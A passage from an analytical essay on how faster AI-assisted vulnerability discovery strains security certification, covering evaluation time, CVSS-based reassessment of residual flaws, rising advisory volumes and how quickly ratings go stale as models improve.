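AI would also make a laboratory's own hours harder to use as evidence. If an evaluator finds a flaw in two days with a public agent, an outsider could perhaps do the same. If the agent had also read the developer's source code, the evaluator would have to estimate how long the search would take without the code. Evaluators already make this kind of correction for open samples, but an agent's effect may be harder to separate from that of the information they gave it.

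### Faster reassessment

*Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro) addresses the work that follows certification. When a newly published flaw might affect a certified product, the certificate holder, the laboratory and the certification body may all have to spend time establishing whether the flaw applies to the product and how much attack potential it takes to exploit. If the flaw is too hard for the certificate's assumed attacker to exploit, it counts as "residual" and the certificate can stand.

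More than 40,000 flaws entered the public CVE list in 2024. Malacario and two colleagues at ACN want software to estimate the attack potential of each relevant flaw from its CVSS severity score, which usually already exists. The software would use the parts of CVSS that describe how hard a flaw is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs network access or existing privileges. It would also use parts that change over time, such as whether a simple exploit kit has appeared. They hope this would save time and make the judgement less subjective.

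The saving makes the rating less accurate. CVSS does not record how long an attack takes, how skilled the attacker must be or what the equipment costs, and these factors make up much of an attack potential score. If an AI agent cut an expert's month of work to an afternoon, the parts of CVSS that describe the flaw itself would stay the same. The time-dependent parts could change once someone published an exploit, but not if attackers kept the exploits their agents wrote private. If the software wrongly classed a flaw as residual, a vulnerable product would keep a valid certificate. Malacario and colleagues designed the method to reduce the cost of maintaining certificates, and do not claim that it accounts for attackers who use AI.

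The security research group Cisco Talos counted 1,415 vulnerability advisories in Microsoft's October 2026 release and 975 in September's, up from an average of about 100 a month before June. Many of these won't concern certified products, but a procedure that takes up three organisations' time for each relevant flaw would be hard to sustain with an increase on that scale. *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026), published by Talos, argues for the broader change of continuous independent testing of security products.

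Liles argues that AI reduces the expertise and effort an attack needs, and that defenders have less time before attackers exploit a flaw. Independent testers would therefore keep checking whether fixes work and how quickly a product detects and contains an attack. This would give customers more recent evidence than a certificate from several years ago. Liles acknowledges that researchers still have to find out which methods work and what they cost to sustain. Continuous testing would also need a rule for deciding when a bad result should affect a certificate.

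Some certification bodies are already working on parts of this problem. The Rome programme listed a talk from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security on monitoring products after certification and one from Germany's BSI on fixed-time certification, in which the evaluation has a set length. A time limit makes certification faster and its cost more predictable, but it also limits the difficulty of the attacks the laboratory can attempt. Neither title mentions AI, so this work may help against faster attackers even if they didn't prompt it.

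### Months of evaluation and new models

ENISA estimates that testing a new chip takes about three person-months, not counting the vulnerability analysis beforehand or the certification body's review afterwards. Even a short certification can therefore overlap with several model releases. Suppose a laboratory began work in July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and the certification body issued the certificate in early December. In those five months, OpenAI's leading models went from failing every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network to solving it every time.

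If the evaluators estimated in August how long an outsider would need to find a flaw in the product, based on the models available then, their estimate could be too high by December. They could update it before finishing, but another model might come out during the certification body's review. At some point they have to stop updating and rate the product against the attackers they know about.

The gap is wider for the rules themselves. The last revision of the smartcard document took ten months. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which implies roughly sevenfold growth over ten months. By the time a revision takes effect, attackers could have much stronger models than the ones tested for it, though their attacks would not necessarily be seven times faster.

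How long a rating stays valid as AI models improve depends on the product. A chip that attackers can only attack in a laboratory may keep its score through several model releases. But if a software product's rating depends mainly on how much expert time an attack takes, it could be out of date before the certification body issues the certificate.
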